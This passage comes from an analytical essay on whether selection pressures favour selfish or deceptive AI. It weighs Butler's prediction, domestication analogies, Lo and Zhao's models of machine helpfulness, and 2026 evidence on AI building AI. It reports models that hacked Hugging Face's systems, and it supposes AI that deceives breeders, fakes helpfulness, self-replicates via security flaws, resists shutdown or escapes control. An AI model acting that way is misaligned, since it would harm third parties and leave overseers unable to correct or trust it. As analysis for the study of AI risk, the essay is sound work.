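Whether the lawless agents win depends on law enforcement as well as the market. If regulators catch one crime in ten and fine the company twenty times what it gained, crime loses money on average. Hendrycks allowed for this by supposing that fines might not exceed profits, so his conclusion depends on how well governments enforce the law.

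His use of "selfish" also makes the argument look stronger than it is. He applies the word to any behaviour that spreads an agent's information to the detriment of others, whether or not the agent intends this, and he said that an AI that leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that definition, a combine harvester that replaces farm workers can also be selfish. AI that is selfish in this sense will plausibly spread, but it is much harder to show that it will deceive people and seek power.

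*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticised Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion by verbal argument when biology and economics are full of formal models. The criticism was fair, because building a model would require specifying how large the gains from bad behaviour are and who bears the harm. Lo and Zhao have since built such a model.

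### Dogs, airliners and reactors

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this implies much. Their paper *The Selfish Machine* uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework, which rates how Darwinian a population is on several scales, such as how accurately traits pass to offspring and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. A population can rate high on one scale and low on another. Empires, for example, can grow at different rates without having clear offspring, while most computer viruses have offspring but produce no new variants.

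Boudry and Friederich place AI towards the less Darwinian end for three reasons. Engineers often make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidental ones. Companies borrow features from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Most important, people with some foresight choose which systems to keep. Tangled descent is the weakest reason, because bacteria also swap genes and still evolve resistance to drugs. Foresight is a stronger reason, because it affects which traits survive.

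They therefore compare AI with domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Lewontin's conditions hold for both dogs and wolves, but breeders have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. OpenAI's staff could reject versions that behaved badly.

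Domesticated machines can still be dangerous. People breed fighting dogs, and an army that wanted lethal machines could select for them while keeping full control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection does not favour selfish machines by default when the people doing the selecting want something else.

One objection is that an intelligent machine might work out which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. They reply that a machine would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes its conclusion. This is a good answer to anyone who says that breeding would create selfishness out of nothing, but not to Christiano, whose argument needs only one influence-seeking policy to turn up by chance among the many tried during training. They say that such a case would not be Darwinian unless the trait built up over many generations. That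 may be the right use of the word, but a company that had trained such a model would still be in trouble.

*The Selfish Machine* cites Butler's 1863 letter and says that many early predictions relied on an outdated belief that evolution leads towards perfection. This is a reasonable criticism of the letter's talk of "gigantic strides", but it does not address the better argument in *Erewhon* about competition between owners. Boudry and Friederich discuss that argument, without attributing it to Butler, when they ask whether competition between companies would override what people want.

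They answer with the history of airliners. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power stations have also become safer, although critics had expected competition to lower their standards.

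These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. But an air crash is public, and its victims include the airline's customers. A customer whose AI agent makes money by quietly deceiving strangers may have no complaint. Airliners also became safer partly because investigators could find out why they crashed, which is much harder with a neural network.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than a reactor, so it can go wrong in more ways, and that engineers understand it less well. But they argue that having many uses also brings in many testers and regulators, who each select for something different. They also point out that breeders worked for millennia without understanding heredity. Their own example shows the risk of doing so, since some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

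### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which variants compete in an open environment, selection arises without anyone setting a standard, and human control erodes. Thomas Ray's Tierra was a small, contained ecosystem, and it soon produced parasites.

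The breeder scenario is much the same as Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and the authors accept that it is safer. Stuff reports that they think continued breeder-like control would make evolvable AI less likely to dominate people or outcompete them for resources. But they doubt that the control would last.

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, traits that don't help either escape human control. AI companies, however, select for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that this may make a system better at deceiving its breeders and getting away from them. People control cattle because people are cleverer, and selecting AI for intelligence reduces that advantage.

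Butler also expected people to make machines more independent, but the only reason he gave for a useful machine becoming hard to control was that people would come to depend on it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that the quality that makes an AI useful may also help it escape.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence but has to come from a programmer or from many generations of blind selection. Chess computers do show that one kind of cognitive ability can grow without any loss of control. But a chess program cannot send an email, while companies want AI agents to write software, use computers and carry out long plans, which are the skills an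 agent would need to escape. The chess example does not settle whether such an agent would try to escape.

Tests of behaviour may also miss rare failures. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) calls such tests "phenotypic", meaning that breeders see what a system does but not why. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks. If testers give it 10,000 tasks, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks, they can expect about a thousand failures.

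Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders could not see inside their animals either. But a company that misjudges a model may already have run millions of copies of it, while a breeder's mistake about one dog is limited to that dog.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Müller and colleagues think AI systems already deceive and could use deception to gain power over people. Boudry holds that today's models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are given. He argues that real deception must serve the deceiver's interests, and that a model has no interests because its chances of being copied do not depend on whether a particular lie succeeds.

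This last claim is too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, the company may train the next one to flatter them too, so dishonesty can affect which traits persist even if the model wants nothing. Boudry argues more convincingly that companies usually retrain models caught lying, which selects against lying. But, as Christiano feared, such retraining also favours lies that nobody catches.

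### One breeder or a million

Boudry's comparison with livestock depends on the herd having an owner. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, thousands of people can copy and modify it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this resembles an ecology more than a farm. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform selects for whatever keeps people watching, and a criminal selects for whatever gets past a filter.

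Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always had many breeders. Medieval farmers improved their crops without a central plan, often without intending to, and people have bred dogs in many different directions. He thinks varied aims make it less likely that all AI will become one selfish type. If criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

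This is correct, but breeders with different aims can still share a weakness. A bank, an army and a student might want different things from a model, yet all might prefer one that *appears* to have done its job. Hendrycks listed the appearance of usefulness among the traits that could spread widely. Breeders could spread it without intending to, as in Darwin's unconscious selection.

They also dispute how to classify some of the methods that AI developers use. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to have offspring, and because they write code, they can become better at modifying one another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such systems are gradually becoming more like an ecosystem.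 Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests and so decided what counted as success.

Boudry is right about the present arrangement, since none of these agents controls its own reproduction. But the tests reward programming skill, not obedience, so a change that made an agent slightly less obedient could survive if it also made the agent a better programmer.

There is a little experimental evidence on how such side effects arise. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

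In one market the researchers fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. In another they ignored mistakes but charged one unit per token, the fragment of text companies use to measure a model's output. They replaced each bankrupt agent by choosing one of the five most profitable survivors and having the language model write a variation on its prompt. The agents never learned how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, so they could not plan around the rules.

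Over 25 rounds, average accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but the model tended to be right when it worked through a problem at length, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. One that used 160 lost 60 a round and lasted until the 17th, so the market favoured agents that lost money more slowly, even though they still failed. In eight of the ten runs in this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random instead, average accuracy rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change. Since accuracy did not fall in that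 version, the mutations themselves probably did not cause the collapse.

The experiment partly supports both sides. It supports the warning that selection for one trait can change another that nobody was monitoring. But the researchers controlled all the reproduction, and the agents became bad at arithmetic, not power-hungry. The fault lay in a badly chosen selection standard, much as Wiener feared, and a real customer would presumably notice that nine in ten answers were wrong.

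A similar experiment could test the main claim about breeding for intelligence. Researchers would select agents for skill at long, practical tasks and ignore how readily they accepted correction or a shutdown. They would measure both traits over many generations and compare the results with a population copied at random. If agents became harder to correct as they became more skilful, just as answers became less accurate as they got shorter in the earlier experiment, Müller and colleagues would have good evidence for their claim. If the agents stayed equally easy to correct, Boudry's comparison with chess computers would seem a better guide. But that result would be weak evidence unless the researchers could detect agents that behaved well only during tests.

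### Machines that reproduce unsupervised

Despite these disagreements, neither side wants AI systems to reproduce without supervision. Boudry and Friederich say that if such systems competed for many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry now supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, and thinks it plausible that some will get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction, because partial control would favour the systems that escaped it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

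Boudry published a shorter version of his argument as a commentary in PNAS, where he wrote that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close such evolution is. They had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that he had misunderstood them. They meant that people had known how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated the routes more strictly. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, some by exploiting security flaws, though they granted that evolution had not produced this ability.

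They also argued that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry distrusts this precautionary principle because it tends to ignore what people lose by forgoing a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from polluted air. His objection has force against restrictions on AI in general, but much less against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because few people would lose anything valuable. Boudry himself supports that ban.

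A ban needs some way to tell when a breeder has lost control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a deployed system for five things:

- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can change them;
- whether something, such as profit or the evasion of filters, favours some versions over others;
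- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

An agent that rewrites its own prompt and remembers the changes has some of these properties, but people still control its reproduction if they start every copy. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire computing power on their own, and would require developers of high-impact systems to record which versions descend from which. Those records would also help settle the argument. Boudry could no longer call AI fully domesticated if the records showed lineages spreading after their owners had tried to stop them, but the ecosystem would still be a forecast if every version ran only because someone chose to run it.

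Boudry does not think AI would end the world even if it became feral, meaning that it escaped human control of its reproduction. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still behave more like pets than like wolves, because they inherit the traits breeders selected. Feral AI might likewise start out fairly docile. That would help at first, but Boudry says attempts to stamp it out would favour the versions hardest to destroy.

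Boudry also finds comfort in the fact that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This comparison is reassuring only while machines need people, the same condition Butler put on the machines' kindness in 1863. A parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them, but an AI lineage with its own computers and electricity would survive without people. It would be a competitor rather than a parasite, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that an efficient replicator could sooner or later divert resources that people need to live.

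## Does dependence on humans make machines treat them well?

Butler based his conjecture on how well people treat the horses, dogs and cattle they depend on. In 1863 nobody could check what would happen to these animals once people stopped needing them. Engines have since replaced working horses, and census takers recorded how the number of horses changed.

### What happened to the horses

For a long time, new machines did not reduce the number of horses. The number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell 88%, from 25.2 million in 1920 to fewer than 3 million in 1959, according to census counts in the US Department of Agriculture's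 *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, the farm news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026) reports. The farm counts leave out town horses, which made up 13.2% of all American horses in 1900, according to census figures in Roberts's *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*.

Farmers replaced horses with tractors for economic reasons, not because they disliked horses. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, explained that tractors did more work in less time and, in one study of the American South, cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. The number of working horses also fell in Britain, the country Butler had in mind. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that England's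 working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and numbered fewer than two million by 1924. He adds that every horse could still have kept its job at some wage, but that wage no longer covered the horse's feed.

Owners responded partly by breeding fewer horses. In USDA's table, births fell 59%, from about 1.2 million foals in the year before the 1920 census to 495,000 in the year before the 1930 census, while the total number of horses fell 32%. They also got rid of animals they already had. From 1948 to 1958, by Csorba's figures, slaughterhouses turned about 40% of the horses and mules that left farms into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

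Butler named both horses and dogs as animals that people look after. Within a century, people were feeding horses to dogs. Few owners needed their dogs the way farmers had needed horses, but they liked having them. Some people felt the same about horses, whose numbers later recovered a little. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* cites a count of 3.7 million horses and related animals on American farms in 2002, 19.3% more than in 1997. So people can be kind to animals they don't need, but Butler's conjecture gives no reason to expect machines to be kind to people they don't need.

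The figures measure how many horses there were, not how well people treated them. A riding horse may have a better life than a plough horse had, and a foal that is never born does not suffer. The figures also do not show that machines will displace workers as they displaced horses. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that this might happen. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, he seemed to be right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but its long rise ended there. Albrecht objects in *You are not a horse* that such warnings assume machines will become perfect substitutes for people, which is the point in dispute.

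Horses also had no say in whether anyone built tractors, while people still decide whether to build AI. The case is good evidence about what a dependent population can expect once its owners stop needing it, which is the outcome "Gradual Disempowerment" warns about. It doesn't help predict whether or when machines will stop needing people.

### Help as insurance

Butler's comparison has another flaw, which matters even while machines still need people. A farmer benefited from feeding his horses well because they pulled his own plough. Machines do not own particular people. If one lineage of AI systems uses its resources to keep people healthy, those people can repair and build machines of every lineage, including rivals that did nothing to help them. The helpful lineage supplies all the resources but gets only part of the benefit, so its rivals should outgrow it.

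Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, begin their paper with Butler's sentence about machines treating us kindly and ask when selection might favour helpful machines. In their model, each lineage is a group of AI copies that inherit the same tendency to help. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either does something useful for people, such as running public-health services, or puts everything it earns into making more copies. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth.

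The copies in a lineage also share software, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can affect all of them at once, and someone then has to restore them. If people restore the copies that helped and abandon the others, helping improves a copy's chances of surviving a failure, even though it is a disadvantage in normal times. The machines do not have to plan this or feel gratitude.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cycle is a year, and 80% of years are normal. In a normal year, a helpful copy leaves 1.2 copies and a self-serving copy leaves 2. In the other 20% of years, there is a shared failure, and people then restore every helpful copy but no self-serving ones, so a helpful copy leaves 1 copy and a self-serving copy leaves none. The table shows how lineages with different habits grow over ten years that include two failures.

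| Share of behaviour that is helpful | Growth in a normal year | Growth in a failure year | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | × 1.8 | × 0.25 | 6.9 |
| Half | × 1.6 | × 0.5 | 10.7 |
| Three quarters | × 1.4 | × 0.75 | 8.3 |
| All | × 1.2 | × 1 | 4.3 |

A self-serving copy leaves more copies on average, 1.6 a year against 1.16 for a helpful one. But growth multiplies from year to year, so a single year with no copies ends a purely self-serving lineage, however well it did before. The lineage that helps half the time does best in the long run. When people restore only helpful machines and machines cannot restore themselves, the best share of time to spend helping is the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of growth that a helpful copy gives up, to a maximum of 1. Here the chance of a failure is 0.2 and a helpful copy gives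 up 0.8 of 2 copies, or 40%, so the best share is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Even under the conditions most favourable to people, then, machines would treat them kindly half the time, and less often if failures were rarer.

### Two thresholds

The insurance loses value if machines can restore themselves. Suppose a self-serving copy in the illustration leaves 0.2 copies after a failure instead of 0, while a helpful one still leaves 1. The best share of helpful behaviour then drops from 50% to 30%. If each self-serving copy leaves more than about 0.38 copies after a failure, selection no longer favours any helpfulness.

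To state this threshold in general, let *p* be the chance of a failure and *c* the fraction of growth that helping costs. Lo and Zhao show that, however accurately people choose whom to restore, helpfulness disappears once

(machines' own restoration) / (restoration by people) ≥ *p* / ((1 − *p*)*c*).

In the illustration, the right-hand side is 0.2/(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.625. The 0.38 is the approximate part of a helpful copy's recovery to 1 that comes from its own efforts, and people supply the other 0.62. If failures happen in only 2% of cycles and the loss from helping is 10%, helpfulness disappears once machines have only about a fifth as much restoring power as people.

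The other threshold concerns people's accuracy. Say that they restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*, so that 0.5 means they cannot tell them apart. Even if machines have no way to restore themselves, selection favours some helpfulness only when

*s* > ((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*).

In the illustration, people must be right more than 72% of the time, or more than about 86% with the rarer failures. If people restore all machines equally, as a hospital might after a power cut, no lineage gains by helping. This result damages Butler's conjecture most, because machines could depend on people completely and still gain nothing by being useful to them.

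Harsher punishment doesn't make up for poor judgement. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge one machine in ten and reduce the reproduction of any they think self-serving. Honest help is the winning strategy when the reduction is 30%, but a 90% reduction favours machines that spend resources to look helpful, because inspectors never catch these fakes and sometimes punish honest helpers by mistake.

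### Who does the checking?

Somebody has to find out which machines have been helpful, and that takes time and money. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check before restoring a machine and those who don't. If helpful machines give everyone cleaner water, people who never check benefit without spending that time and money. In the model, the checkers then leave fewer descendants and eventually die out, and the machines' helpfulness disappears too. Checking can survive if checkers receive some extra benefit, but it may also require enough checkers at the start, because when too few people check, few machines are helpful and checking brings little reward.

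Treating checking as a hereditary trait is odd, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and a person can stop checking in an afternoon. But people are tempted to leave the work to others whether or not they inherit the tendency. Governments have dealt with the same problem in food safety by paying inspectors out of taxes, so a society that recognised the danger could probably do something about it.

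### How dependence ends

In the model, one way a lineage of machines could become less dependent on humans is by putting resources into its own backups instead of helping people. In the illustration, helping people reduces the lineage by 0.8 copies in a normal year and saves one copy in a failure year. If putting the same resources into spare data centres saved more than one copy in a failure year, the best strategy would be to stop helping people altogether rather than split resources between the two.

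Dependence can also weaken as machines multiply, even without new technology. Suppose engineers can restore a million copies after a failure. If the number of machines grows from one million to ten million, each can expect a tenth as much human help, while its own ability to recover stays the same. Lo and Zhao prove that if the machines can keep multiplying without people, helpfulness eventually disappears permanently. Farmer and Belin had expected self-modification to end the dependence, but here growth in numbers can end it too.

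Breeding helpful machines first would only delay the shift towards self-serving ones. In another of their examples, helping people reduces a machine's reproduction by 5%, and there are 50 AI generations to one human generation. If people restore machines whether or not they have been helpful, and failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful lineages to self-serving ones falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. Feral AI might start out docile, as a reader of Boudry's essay suggested, but it might not stay docile.

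### What complete dependence guarantees

Lo and Zhao prove a weak version of the conjecture for machines that cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer machines, so each failure destroys more of them and the machines do less harm. They therefore cannot drive the human population to zero. In one simulation, people decline, the machines collapse, people recover, and the machines grow again. Boudry made a similar point about parasites and their hosts. This dependence protects the species, but it would be little comfort to anyone alive during a decline. The machines in that simulation also help only a fifth of the time.

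Once machines can grow without people, the result may depend on luck. Two simulations begin identically, but one has five failures in the first human generation and the other has one. The five failures hold the machines back long enough for people to multiply and strengthen the incentive to help. With only one failure, the machines multiply too quickly and the human population declines towards zero.

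Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of settings, all for machines that could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helpfulness to keep the human population growing in only 2.4% of the combinations. This figure is not a probability of survival, because nobody has good estimates of the settings. Using more favourable ranges for four of them raised the figure to 99.7%.

### How far to trust the model

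The results are too pessimistic because most of them assume that people reward helpful machines only after failures. Even in normal times, companies already run more copies of the models that customers pay for. If payments gave each helpful copy in the illustration 0.8 extra copies in a normal year, helping would no longer reduce a lineage's growth, and lineages that always helped would win. In the random draws, adding a modest reward raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. However, customers reward whatever helps them, which may hurt someone else.

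The model also assumes that each copy acts independently, which makes its results too hopeful. Independence lets a lineage reduce its risk by having some copies help while others don't, but copies of one AI model may well behave alike. If all copies in the illustration had to make the same choice each year, full helpfulness would stop being the best policy once self-serving copies could restore themselves to about 0.13, instead of 0.38.

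The model also assumes that self-serving AI harms people, and it mostly leaves out the companies that decide which systems to copy. As long as those companies keep control, their choices matter more than which systems get repaired after a failure. The model is most useful for a later time when machines still need people but people no longer choose which machines multiply.

Butler expected machines to depend on people until they could reproduce by themselves, but in the illustration, machines already have no reason to treat people well when people still provide about 60% of the restoration after a failure. Dependence therefore protects people only while machines depend on them heavily, and only if people direct their help to the machines that help them.

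## Which early predictions hold up

Machines still depend heavily on people, so nobody can yet test Butler's conjecture. Other early predictions are easier to compare with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Rules for grading

Grading a prediction fairly requires stating both the prediction and its author's reason for it before looking at the evidence. Someone in 1950 might have predicted that computers would beat people at chess because computers would come to enjoy winning. The prediction would have come true, but the reason would have been wrong, so its success would be no reason to trust that person's next prediction.

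Some early predictions have missed their dates. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in 1978 or by 2000, and Moore's artificial plants and Joy's molecular assemblers are also overdue. Moravec's forecast of computer speed held up better. Graphics cards for home computers were doing roughly ten trillion calculations a second by 2017, about twelve years before he expected a desk computer to reach that speed.

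Some predictions also seem to come true by luck. If a writer makes ten loosely worded predictions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of seeming to come true by accident, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. People still read Butler partly because he looks right, and most Victorians whose forecasts failed are out of print.

Much of the newest evidence comes from companies that sell AI. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public information about AI's role in AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by those companies.

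### Competition between owners

Butler's professor argued that owners must keep improving their machines because those who don't will lose to those who do. Recent spending is consistent with this: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after the first quarter. The spending shows that owners want better machines, but it doesn't establish Butler's claim that competition leaves them no choice.

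More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, but this one had apparently already happened. In October the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

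Anthropic survived the delay and listed its shares in November, so the penalty was much milder than the ruin that Butler's professor described. Competition can also reward caution. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing its rivals to superintelligence. Butler was still right about both the result and the main reason for it, and no other early writer did as well.

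### Machines that design machines

Wright and Campbell imagined machines that design their successors, and Good expected this to set off an intelligence explosion. There is now good evidence that machines help design machines, but much less evidence that an explosion has begun.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also has each new model try to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

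Claude is less reliable at deciding what to do. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

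In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how automated they were. An outsider might have rated some tasks differently.

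This is closer to Campbell's story than to Wright's. F-1 designed its successor by working out a human scientist's half-formed idea. One Anthropic employee describes a similar arrangement today, in which people have the ideas and models carry them out and test them.

Good's explosion requires each generation of machines to speed up the next, without the gains shrinking too quickly. Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company meets it if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. In August Anthropic estimated that the pace had less than doubled. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current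 ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models roughly 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

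The estimate depends heavily on the method and data used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test results, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much research. But cautious forecasters have also been wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

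Even a firmly established doubling would not show that an explosion had begun. A series of machines that each improve on the last by 10% can start with the same gain as a series in which each gain is half the one before. People may also slow progress. If machines did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has found that its engineers' review of code has become a bottleneck. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

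### Wiener's literal-minded learners

Wiener predicted that learning machines would pursue the purpose people had given them in ways nobody wanted, and too fast for anyone to stop them. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 bears on both parts of this prediction. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI found its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data.

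The models may have been pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, by means it had not foreseen. If so, they behaved much like Wiener's war-game program, which wins on points but destroys the country it was meant to defend. The timing also fits Wiener's other worry, since OpenAI discovered the attack only after it had happened. Samuel could still have said that the models had no will of their own and had only derived a "subsidiary intention" from their instructions. That may be correct, but it would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack.

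Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give Wiener's point a mathematical form. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. Say that action A succeeds 70% of the time. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if its members choose A 70% of the time, since a lineage that always chose A would die out the first time B succeeded. If *p* is the chance that A succeeds and *f* is how often members choose it, the growth lost per generation, measured in logarithms, is

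*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *f* at 50%, the loss is 0.082, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Suppose its members generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that an evaluator scores highest, but the evaluator wrongly treats 90% as ideal. The lineage improves until *f* reaches 70% and then gets worse, while its scores keep rising. At 90% the loss is 0.154, or about 14%, so the lineage ends up worse off than when it started. Trying more variants gets it to 90% sooner. Natural selection may eventually correct the error, because it acts on actual results instead of scores, but this can be slow.

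One break-in does not show how often such things happen. Mint reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action agents try to take on the main internal platform before they carry it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000, some of which may have been harmless. Such a monitor partly answers Wiener's worry about speed. But he wanted people to stay involved, and people see about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that another system flags each week. Wiener's prediction holds up fairly well if it is read as describing a serious hazard rather than what learning machines do most of the time.

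### Whether people can stop

Butler argued that people could no longer give up their machines, and Joy feared that commercial competition would make it very hard to renounce dangerous technologies. But AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered the Hugging Face attack. Training to prepare its latest models for release stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause with no fixed end.

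On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Both points are fair, although a company that lied about the delay in its prospectus would risk legal trouble. The pauses were also short given the pace of the work. Even if six weeks of delay had stopped all progress, a company working twice as fast as before for the other 46 weeks of the year would still have made nearly 1.8 years of progress at its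 old pace.

People can stop particular machines for a few weeks, which is more than Butler's gloomiest passages allowed. His argument about competition holds up, because no company stopped for long while its rivals continued. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. President Trump rejected new rules in September, and the claim that people cannot stop developing machines remains untested because nobody has yet tried a verified stop by all the leading developers.

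### Lost skills and lost work

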